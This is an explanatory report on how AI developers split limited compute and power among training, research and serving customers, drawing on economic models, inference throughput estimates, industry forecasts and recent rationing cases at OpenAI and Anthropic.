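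The condition works for any number of uses. Rybin (2026), in *Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search*, applies it to three uses in chess programs: training, inference, and exact algorithms such as tables of solved endgames. From public data, he estimates that doubling training compute adds about 26 rating points, doubling inference compute about 110, and doubling compute for exact algorithms about 3. The best shares are proportional to these gains, roughly 18%, 80% and 2%. Because the program trains only once but searches anew in every game, the training budget for a known number of games should grow relative to the budget for each game, while the shares of the total stay the same. Rybin conjectures that every class of problem has such fixed ratios, but he has proved it only for some simplified models of tree search.

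For an AI developer, the obvious third use is research: the experiments that make later training runs better. Let performance depend on T^α × I^β × R^ρ, where R is the power for research. With α = β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best division of 1,000 MW is:

- Training: 1,000 MW × 1/2.5 = 400 MW
- Inference: 1,000 MW × 1/2.5 = 400 MW
- Research: 1,000 MW × 0.5/2.5 = 200 MW

This is only an illustration, because the value of ρ is invented. One cannot infer ρ from how companies divide their spending either, because the formula can reproduce any split if the exponents are chosen to fit. For example, it reproduces OpenAI's estimated split for 2024 ($0.5 billion for final runs, $4.5 billion for other R&D and $1.8 billion for inference) with α = 0.28, ρ = 2.5 and β = 1. Only separate measurements of the exponents could show whether that split was a good one.

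What counts as training also affects the test of Epoch AI's original rule. OpenAI spent about a fifth of the relevant compute on training if only final runs count, and almost three-quarters if all R&D counts. Both figures are consistent with the loose claim that compute for training and inference should differ by less than a factor of ten, but not with an even split.

The condition applies only to uses that get some power, since a use whose first megawatt is worth less than the last one elsewhere should get nothing. Large training runs come in blocks of a hundred megawatts or more, so a developer can't always adjust by one. The condition also concerns the last megawatt, which is easy to confuse with the average one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a typical cost of $10 million to $15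 million. Because this revenue figure is an average, it doesn't show that serving customers is the best use of the last megawatt. That megawatt may serve free users or the customers who pay least, and its value could be much lower.

### Where the exchange ends

Epoch AI thinks the most plausible weakness in its argument is that the known trade-offs might "run out of steam". Suppose a developer starts with 1 unit of training and 10,000 of inference, and can trade a tenfold increase in training for a tenfold cut in inference only once. It can move to 10 and 1,000 but no further, so training still gets only about 1% of the total. An even split is possible only if the trade-off continues until the two amounts are equal.

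Inference can't fully replace training either. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation in which a planner divides finite compute between training and inference. In it, extra inference extends what a trained model can do, but only up to a cap. For tasks beyond that cap, the planner has to train a larger model. Training therefore widens the range of tasks AI can do, while inference mostly determines how much of that work gets done. If customers want tasks that are too complex for a developer's current model, the developer can't meet that demand just by giving more power to serving them.

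Newer experiments confirm that developers should plan training and inference together. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 small language models to predict how performance depends on model size, training data and the number of attempts at each task. The compute that a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) uses for one attempt is enough for ten attempts by a model a tenth of that size. With equal training compute, the smaller model can also learn from ten times as much data. The usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter would give the large model 1.4 trillion tokens, so the small one would get 14 trillion, or 2,000 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that the best models were much smaller than the usual rule recommends and trained on much more data per parameter. When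 they trained such models, these beat the conventional ones on eight tasks.

The result supports the exchange, but it doesn't determine how to divide the power. Roberts and colleagues set separate limits for training and inference, and looked for the best model within both. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than a leading commercial model. Their measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a customer who can't tell which of ten answers is correct benefits less from the extra attempts.

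Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, questions the assumption that the exponents are constant. In his simple statistical model, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and more training makes this fall steeper, up to a limit set by how hard the tasks are. If the exponent rose from 0.5 to 1, 100 attempts would cut failures by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Extra training therefore makes inference more valuable at first. Levi concludes that a developer should train until the curve stops getting steeper and then put additional compute into attempts. He found similar patterns in image labeling and school mathematics problems, but the theory covers only a linear model with a perfect checker. If large models behave the same way, an even split could be wrong for a model still early in training, even if it is right for a mature one.

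### When better models bring in more revenue

The analysis so far either holds the number of requests fixed or lets it drop out of the formula. But companies also train better models to attract customers or charge more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) includes this incentive in a model of a single profit-maximizing firm, which chooses the size of its language model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. A better language model raises the price customers will pay, but each additional token sold lowers it.

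Under their profit function, a model is the most profitable size when the added cost of making it slightly larger equals the extra revenue from the better model. Making it 1% larger, with 1% more data to match, raises the training bill by about 2% and the serving bill by 1%. A firm that looked only at its training bill would build too large a model, because it would overlook the higher cost of serving each token.

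Hao and Merrill also ask whether the training boom makes commercial sense. They calculate that profitable training spending can grow at most about 4.1-fold a year if the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality. They compare this with actual growth of fivefold and conclude that developers are spending too much, unless demand rises almost in proportion to quality. But the fivefold figure is for computation, while their limit is for dollars. They put the yearly improvement in computation per dollar at 1.37-fold, so spending would have grown by 5 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 3.6 times a year, which is within the limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training spending is excessive. The model also leaves out competitors and any help that AI gives to AI research. It lets the firm buy as much compute as it likes, so it is better suited to setting a budget than to dividing a fixed supply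 of power.

One can adapt the idea to fixed power by treating revenue as the power for serving customers multiplied by the revenue per megawatt of serving, which training raises. If 1% more training power raises revenue per megawatt by x%, the best ratio of training to serving power is x. An even split is best only if doubling the training power doubles the revenue per megawatt. If doubling it adds 20%, training should get about 210 MW of the 1,000. This calculation, which seems to favor customers strongly, compares a company with its own past and ignores its rivals. A developer that stops improving its models may lose most of its revenue within months, and the return on training is then the revenue it avoids losing.

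### Serving pays now, training pays later

A megawatt that serves customers earns money this month, while one used for training earns nothing until the new model is on sale. To compare the two, the developer has to discount the later revenue and allow for the chance that it never arrives. Computing also gets cheaper over time, which Epoch AI mentions as a reason more of it might eventually go to inference.

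Business growth shifts the best division toward training. Suppose that this year's training improves next year's service, that α = β, and that the developer weights each year's performance by the size of that year's business. The best ratio of training to inference is then the growth factor of the business divided by one plus the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10% and no growth, training gets 476 MW of the 1,000. If next year's business is three times as large, training gets 732 MW. Business can grow this fast on fixed power if revenue per megawatt rises, as Anthropic's did. The example is only a sketch, but it shows that a fast-growing company can reasonably put well over half of its power into training, even under a theory in which an even split is best for a stable company.

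Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money even though each model is profitable.

Amodei expects companies to settle near the middle because a developer needs customers to raise money and buy next year's compute, but would lose them if it stopped training and fell behind. He also said that the returns to training are logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same gain. Raising training from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion compute budget makes the next run only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He said the share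 should be "not 5%, not 95%", and used 50% as a round number, not as Anthropic's target.

But logarithmic returns alone don't keep training's share stable. If every doubling of training power added the same number of dollars, and every megawatt of serving earned a constant amount, the best training budget would be a fixed number of megawatts, and its share would shrink as the fleet grew. The share stays near the middle only if a better model is worth more to a bigger business. That is plausible, since every customer gets the improvement, but it is an additional assumption.

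### When demand decides the split

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that developers know how much demand there will be. According to Amodei, they don't, and this uncertainty matters more than the choice of a target. A company orders its data centers a year or two ahead, and customer demand then determines how much of the capacity is left for research. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and the half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, the company would have 7 to 10 GW. The middle row of the table shows his example, and the other two rows apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

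| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Compute left for training and research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Profit in this example results largely from a wrong forecast. A company that underestimates demand makes a lot of money but has little compute for research, while one that overestimates demand has plenty of compute for research but loses money. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". The uncertainty also limits how much compute a company can buy in total. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that he buys more cautiously than competitors because even a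 slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

Anthropic's own accounts fit the explanation of profit better than the claim that customers determine the split. According to Amodei's example, the excess demand of early 2026 should have reduced research's share, but customers' share fell instead. Anthropic could earn more from each megawatt and turn some demand away, so it evidently had more control over the division than the example implies.

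Patel expects developers to use that control. He estimated the current split at about 60% for training and research and 40% for inference, and predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that inference's share would fall even as each megawatt used for it earned more. His host quantified the investors' objection. A company with 20 GW that moves a tenth of it from customers to training gives up $200 billion a year if each gigawatt could have earned $100 billion a year. By the condition of equal value, the extra 2 GW of training must produce later revenue worth at least that much today, or $220 billion if it arrives in a year and the discount rate is 10%. Patel thinks company boards will accept this because they expect far larger profits from more capable AI. As evidence, he pointed out that Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue growth leveled off. Weaker demand could also explain the leveling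 off, as could Anthropic's decision to hold back its best models, which Patel mentioned himself.

### Best for one company or for everyone?

"Worth the same" also depends on whose gains and losses count. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing to be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. In the model, each developer puts half of its compute into research and arrives after 18 months. A single rule for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would delay arrival to 69 months. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, that corresponds to a research share of less than 0.1%. Such a small share is enough because total compute doubles every six months, so the amount going to research still becomes large by then.

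This extreme result relies on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan treats as a scenario, not an estimate. He also imposed the 50% share and worked out how strong competition must be to produce it, so the model doesn't independently support an even split. The developers' payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. The model does show how rivalry can push the research share above the level the same companies would choose together.

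*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does take customers into account. A regulator starts from a division of 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research, and wants more for safety. It should take the compute from whichever use loses less for the same reduction in risk. Customers would lose service now, while a cut to capability research would delay both the better model and the day when the compute behind that research becomes free to serve customers. If customers could use nearly all of the freed compute at once, that delay is a large loss, and the compute for safety should come from customers. If they could use little of it, some should come from capability research too.

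According to Gan, the answer also changes once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, because a cut then causes less delay. He argues that Anthropic is past this point, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users. Without them the share is about 66%, and not all of that is research, so Anthropic may be above or below 64%.

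## How does growing demand from customers change the division?

When customers want more than a developer can serve, the developer can take power from training, add capacity, serve more requests per megawatt, or leave some demand unmet. The pressure on training depends on how fast demand grows compared with capacity. Analysts usually measure both in tokens.

### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

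Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply with demand. It appeared in May in a series that Epoch AI says represents only its authors' views. The paper estimates supply as the number of tokens a second the world could produce if all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran a single model, Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

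Answering a request has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole request at once and stores intermediate results in memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the parameters and the stored results from memory again. The estimate assumes that each stage takes as long as calculating or moving data, whichever is slower. The table shows the times for one rack of 72 GB200s handling B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

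| Stage | Time to calculate | Time to move data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005B ms |
| Decode | 0.5B ms | 868 + 0.5B ms |

The fixed 868 ms is the time the rack spends reading the parameters. They take up 500 GB, which the rack can read in about 0.87 ms, and it must read them 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens. All B requests share each reading, so larger batches take less rack time per token.

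Prefill leaves the memory connection almost idle and decode leaves calculating power idle, so providers can start the prefill of the next batch during the decode of the current one. For a batch of B requests, the cycle then takes 1.5B ms or 869 + 0.5B ms, whichever is longer. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 requests at once and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond 870 requests, a larger batch slows down each user's answer without raising total output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this point at just 130 requests. The estimate also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but only while the speed of moving data is the limit.

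Real systems are slower, because chips also have to wait for each other and software is imperfect. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, on Nvidia chips. The runs came from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection. The uncorrected predictions were on average five times too high, though less so for the fastest systems. Epoch AI then adjusted its predictions to best fit the runs, assuming that chips reach 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each step takes an extra 5 ms. This lowers the predicted output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. Even the fastest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the result for a rack is an extrapolation.

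| Input and output per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | Average programming agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

At 2,090 W of IT power per GB200, a rack needs about 150 kW. One megawatt could therefore power enough racks to generate about 2.7 million tokens a second in response to short requests. If long requests slow a GB200 rack as much as they slow the whole fleet, the same racks would generate only about 66,000 tokens a second. A developer can need far more power when its customers switch from chatting to running agents, even if it gains no new customers.

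The world's AI computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. Epoch AI finds that token capacity grows at the slower of these two rates.

The evidence about customer demand is much weaker. Google said it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together handle 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year.

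Epoch AI also asks how many tokens the world's programmers would use if they all worked like the heaviest users. About 14 million programmers use AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. At these rates, 14 million programmers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. To reach the upper figure, they would have to spend an average of $300 a day, the most those Apple engineers are allowed.

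### How near is a shortage?

Epoch AI concludes from these figures that a shortage of compute is probably near, particularly for long agent sessions. The growth rates support this conclusion better than the totals do. At 25,000 input tokens per request, the chips in the estimate could handle 156 billion input and output tokens a second, about 30 times the traffic that Exponential View counted. Even 4 billion output tokens for programmers would fit within the 6 billion available.

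Programmers' demand exceeds supply only for long sessions, where supply is 500 million tokens a second. That comparison is inconsistent, because Epoch AI calculated the Meta and Apple demand figures with 25 input tokens for every output token, while the supply figure assumes 128. If Meta's employees had used 128, the lower demand figure would be about 30 million tokens a second instead of 200 million.

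Yet Anthropic was already short of capacity in early 2026. Part of the explanation is that leading models cost more to run than Kimi. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of that price is profit margin, while Kimi's price roughly covers its costs. GPT-5.5 would then be nearly four times as expensive to serve. If all traffic went to models like it, and half of the chips were busy with R&D, the thirtyfold margin would shrink to:

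30 ÷ 3.75 ÷ 2 = 4

With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, this margin would be gone in about 15 months. Individual developers would run short sooner, because they need spare chips for busy hours and cannot use chips that belong to others.

The tenfold growth is an uncertain measure of demand. Epoch AI wants to know how demand grows for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, but the available figures count tokens that companies actually served, from models of unknown and changing size. Prices also changed; GPT-4o, for example, was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been. Companies could serve ten times as many tokens on 3.4 times the capacity only if the average token needed less compute or they used more of their chips for inference. If the compute per token fell by a factor of 2.9 in a year, supply grew exactly as fast as demand. For these reasons, Epoch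 AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain". Rental prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, renting an AI chip for an hour became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026.

### What "inference share" can mean

Commentators often describe growing demand as a rise in inference's share of compute. This can mean its share of all AI computing in the world, its share of one developer's computing, or the share that the developer uses to serve customers. These shares can move in different directions. Consider a developer with 1,000 MW and this invented division:

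| Use | Power |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 300 MW |
| Producing attempts for RL | 200 MW |
| Running research agents | 100 MW |
| Other training and experiments | 400 MW |

Inference takes 600 MW, or 60% of the power, but customers get only 300 MW of that. If the company moves 100 MW from customers to its research agents, customers lose a third of their capacity, but inference still takes 60% because the agents also run on inference.

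AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that leading companies will shift compute away from serving customers and from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It expects them to use more of their compute for later training stages, synthetic data and internal use.

Spending figures mostly show the share that goes to customers, which was about half at OpenAI in 2025 and at most 34% at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Inference's total share must be higher at both companies, because these figures leave out RL attempts and internal agents, but nobody outside the companies knows how much higher.

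The worldwide share is even less informative about any one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Uses of the rest include recommender systems, image and video generators, and open-weight models that other companies run. If OpenAI had switched the half of its compute that it used for research to serving customers, inference's share worldwide would have risen by only 5 to 7.5 percentage points.

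### Where "two-thirds of compute" comes from

The consultancy Deloitte (2025) predicted last November that inference would make up two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. It cites one source for these numbers, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025).

That source is an opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, the chief executive of the chip maker SambaNova. He wrote that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, and described an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025 and that inference would lead from 2026. He gave no data, and the two-thirds figure does not appear in the article. Deloitte may have reached it by continuing the rise in inference's share from a third in 2023 to a half in 2025.

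SambaNova designs its chips for large-scale inference, as Web Summit's *Building AI’s $400B backbone* describes, so Liang has a commercial interest in the prediction. His article is also careless with quantities, giving an Nvidia rack's electricity use as up to 120 kWh a day, which is closer to its hourly use.

Others have since repeated the figure without citing its original source. Business Today (2026) reported it in March as Deloitte's finding. Forkast presented it as confirmation that inference makes up 47% of AI workloads, alongside a forecast that inference will make up 55% of spending on rented AI computing. The share of workloads is a poor guide to the share of power, since one workload may need a single chip and another a whole campus. The research firm Futurum also reports that inference had overtaken training by 2025, but it measures the revenue of AI platforms, not their power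 use.

Forecasts about compute or power differ widely. Besides Deloitte's, they include the property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*, McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*, ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) and the investor Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025).

| Forecaster | When inference overtakes training | Further detail |
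|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | After 2025 | Two-thirds of compute in 2026 |
| JLL | Possibly 2027 | Training drove most AI demand in 2025 |
| McKinsey | By 2030 | More than half of AI compute |
| Brookfield | No date | About 75% of compute demand by 2030 |
| ABI Research | By 2033 | Over 45 GW in 2035, against over 35 GW for training |

Deloitte and JLL disagree even about 2025, although that year was nearly over when Deloitte published its prediction. ABI Research's figures imply that inference would take about 56% of the combined capacity in 2035, well below the share Deloitte predicts for 2026.

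The two-thirds figure could still be about right. Suppose the five largest developers have 45% of the world's AI compute and use half of it for inference. Everyone else would then have to use about 80% of theirs for inference to bring the worldwide share to two-thirds. That is plausible for companies that mostly run recommender systems or models trained by others, but nobody has published a measurement. Even a correct worldwide figure would not show that OpenAI or Anthropic uses two-thirds of its power to serve customers.

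### Inference for customers and inference for training

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the research institute GovAI, distinguishes two uses of inference that these forecasts mostly don't separate. "Inference-at-deployment" is the compute used to answer a user's request. In "inference-during-training", the developer lets a model work longer on tasks to get better results, then trains a model on those results.

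Inference at deployment competes with training for power. Demand for inference can grow even without more customers, because a company can improve answers by letting the model reason for longer. Ord calculates that if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. Keeping the same number running would take 100 times the power. A developer can instead reserve long reasoning for hard problems, or charge for it. OpenAI charged ten times as much for the versions of its models that reasoned longest.

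Some inference is part of training the next model, such as generating the attempts in RL, so a developer can't cut it without cutting training. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act counts this inference as training compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. If a developer's power supply is fixed, doing more of this inference leaves less power for customers or other research, just as a larger pretraining run would.

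Inference during training can also reduce the inference that customers need later. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using its neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the network alone, and DeepMind trained the network to predict them. It repeated this process with the improved network, for a total of 29 million games over 40 days. The final program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players in chess and Go. Without any search, its network still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Training had built part of the benefit of search into the network, which could then provide it with almost no extra computation.

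A developer that did the same with a language model would use more power before release and less on each request afterward. In October 2025, Ord wrote that it was unclear whether repeated rounds would work for language models, and that no company had yet shown that they did. This approach resembles overtraining, and how worthwhile it is depends on how many requests the finished model will serve.

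### Serving more with each megawatt

The most direct way to serve more customers with the same power is to use a smaller model. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and by the estimate above it costs about a quarter as much to serve as GPT-5.5. If a developer uses 400 MW to serve customers and can move half of this load to a model that needs a quarter as much power, the total falls to 200 + 50 = 250 MW. The saving depends on how many customers accept the smaller model, and Kimi K2.6 scores 8 points below GPT-5.5 on the index.

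Software can also change how chips share a limited amount of power. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference* (Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight AMD MI300X chips, which can draw 6,000 W together but were limited to 4,800 W. Some of the chips did only prefill and the others only decode. Raising a chip's power from 400 W to 750 W made prefill up to 1.8 times as fast but decode only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, because decode mostly waits for memory. The software therefore moves power to whichever stage is falling behind, and changes the chips' roles only when it can't move any more power. At peak load, up to twice as many requests met their response-time targets as with a fixed division. Most of the researchers work for AMD. They tested one server and a model with only 8 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model on a large cluster may benefit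 less.

Operators can also limit every chip to less than its rated power. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, measured how this affects 20 AI models on several Nvidia chips. They describe a chip's power draw P with the formula

P = P₀ + aθ^β

where P₀ is the power that the chip draws however fast it works, θ is its speed as a fraction of full speed, and a and β are constants fitted to the measurements. Dividing by speed gives a quantity proportional to the energy for one inference:

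P/θ = P₀/θ + aθ^(β−1)

A very slow chip wastes energy because it draws its fixed power, P₀, for longer. At high speeds, the power that rises with speed dominates, since each further gain in speed takes more power than the last. Energy use is lowest when the chip draws P₀ × β/(β−1). For an A100 chip with P₀ = 120 W and β = 5, this is 150 W, or 37.5% of its rated 400 W. The measured optimum was somewhat higher.

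| | A100 | A10G |
|---|---|---|
| Best power limit, share of rated power | 46% | 43% |
| Energy saved per inference | 29% | 31% |
| Time per request | 1.24 times as long | 1.22 times as long |
| Chips needed for the same output | 1.24 times as many | 1.22 times as many |
| Energy saved with the rest of the server included | 12–18% | 10–16% |

The last row matters most for a site with limited power. Processors, memory and network cards keep drawing power while the slower chip works, so the saving for the whole server is about half that for the chip. Apartsin and Aperstein calculate that 1 MW could serve about 50% more inferences with around 5,500 limited A100s than with fewer A100s at full power. But that megawatt covers only the chips. With the A100 savings in the last row, the gain is:

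1 ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 1.14 to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.22

A developer would therefore get 14–22% more serving from each megawatt. Its customers would have to accept slower answers, which matters more in a live conversation than for an overnight job. In one comparison on the A100, the typical saving was 13% when any gain in speed had value and 28% when an answer only had to arrive by a deadline.

These measurements need confirmation on the chips and models that leading developers use. The A100 is several generations old, and 18 of the 20 models process images. The only test of a language model covered just decode. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that limits would suit decode better than prefill.

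Electricity prices give operators little reason to try limiting their chips' power. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that at $80 per MWh, a $12,000 A100 would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity cost as much as the chip. Cloud customers also pay by the hour, so they pay more for the same work when a power limit slows the chip. For a developer that can't get more power, however, what else it could do with a megawatt matters more than the price of electricity.

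### Do the savings go to training?

Suppose a developer serves its customers with 500 MW, and limiting each chip's power saves 15% of that. This frees 75 MW, but the developer can train with it only if it also has idle chips. It also needs more chips to serve the same number of requests, because each chip works more slowly. If chips run out before power does, as SemiAnalysis argued in March, power limits would leave less compute for training. Smaller models and better software free both chips and power, so they help whether chips or power run out first.

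Growing demand may use up the power saved by greater efficiency. If a token takes half as much power and its price falls accordingly, customers will use more tokens. If they use 1.5 times as many, the 500 MW service needs only 375 MW, and 125 MW can go to training. If they use three times as many, it needs 750 MW. Greater efficiency frees power only if use grows by a smaller factor than efficiency does.

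The past year's figures don't show which case is typical. Epoch AI suggests that more efficient models made the tenfold growth in tokens possible by making new uses affordable. But better models and wider adoption also increased use, and no published figures separate their effects from that of lower prices.

The division shifted in different directions at the two largest independent developers. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for paying customers supported about six times as much revenue in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and research's share of compute grew. At OpenAI, inference spending grew much faster than R&D spending in 2025. Cheaper serving therefore doesn't automatically favor either use. When customers are already waiting, as they were at Anthropic, the developer can use freed capacity to serve them immediately or reserve it for research. Even at Anthropic,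 serving customers took more compute than before, so research gained mainly because total capacity grew.

For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can also meet part of the demand by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand it a third faster each year than the world total. They would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. If customers' demand grew faster than that and efficiency did not make up the difference, the companies would have to turn customers away or take capacity from their own research.

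## How do companies decide who gets capacity when it runs short?

Developers already turn some customers away and hold back some of their own research. In the documented cases from 2024 to 2026, they mostly protected their leading models and their business customers. They took capacity from unprofitable products, flat-rate subscribers and long-term research.

| Decision | Lost capacity | Gained capacity |
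|---|---|---|
| Google pauses research projects, 2024 | Smaller research projects | A large training run |
| OpenAI closes Sora, March 2026 | Consumer video | Coding and business products |
| Anthropic limits use at peak hours, March 2026 | Heavy subscribers | Its other customers |
| SpaceX leases a data center to Anthropic, May 2026 | Nobody, by SpaceX's account | Claude subscribers |
| Meta declines to supply Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Meta's own work, of unknown kind |
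| Google cuts the share of one of Noam Shazeer's teams, by mid-2026 | That team | Another project, not named |

These cases don't include Microsoft, which also has to divide its capacity between cloud customers, its own products and research. Only the SpaceX lease comes with a figure in megawatts; the other cases show which way capacity moved, but not how much.

### OpenAI drops a product

OpenAI's Sora app, which generated videos from text, reached the top of Apple's App Store soon after its release in September 2025, but in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding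 and other productive uses, Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

OpenAI wanted the capacity partly for coding and business products that would run on a new model, code-named Spud, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The closure therefore moved capacity from one group of customers to another, and there is no sign that research gained. The Sora research team kept working, but on simulating the physical world for robotics.

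Compute may not have been the deciding reason OpenAI closed Sora. Sora was unprofitable, copyright holders had complained about it, and OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic among programmers. The closure also didn't free all the capacity at once. The app closed on April 26, but other companies could keep using Sora in their own software until September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Judging by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI has since made plans to bring Sora back. If so, it ranked video below coding only temporarily.

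OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the same kind of ranking in an interview with an investor. She said she spent a lot of time looking for "any last-minute compute available" and that the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it could not pursue. She did not name the projects, so it is unclear whether they were products or research. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, quotes an OpenAI memo that describes compute as "now a product constraint". But OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it had more compute than Anthropic, so it had a reason to stress compute's importance.

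Companies can rank products more easily than research. They can compare the revenue that a video app and a coding tool bring in per chip, but an experiment has no revenue. The reports on Sora don't explain how OpenAI's research leaders rank experiments.

### Anthropic rations its customers

Anthropic's shortage came from its most successful product, the programming tool Claude Code, so it could not solve the problem by dropping a minor one. It used quotas instead. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a certain amount of Claude use in any five-hour period. In late March 2026 Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up this allowance faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that some heavy users then reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes.

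The company also reduced demand in less visible ways. It stopped third-party tools such as OpenClaw from using flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks, which presumably reduced the compute used per answer. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own software, and they pay for each token.

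A higher price would also have reduced demand. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that companies currently prefer limits because they let everyone have some of the service. Developers also compete fiercely for users, who might leave if prices rose. But quotas don't change the fact that, under a flat fee, a subscriber who uses Claude ten times as much costs Anthropic roughly ten times as much and pays the same. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic has responded by moving toward charging for use.

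The quotas did not prevent outages. Claude's API was available for 98.95% of the 90 days to April 8, against the 99.99% that software companies typically promise. In hours, this is:

90 × 24 × 1.05% ≈ 23 hours of outages, against 13 minutes at 99.99%

Outages also ration capacity, but nobody chooses who loses access. The software company Retool moved its AI agent from Claude to an OpenAI model because of outages, although its chief executive still thought Claude was the better model.

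Anthropic was losing such customers in a half-year when research, training and internal use accounted for at least 66% of its compute spending. It may have valued that work more than the lost sales, or it may have been unable to move the capacity to customers quickly enough.

### Renting from rivals

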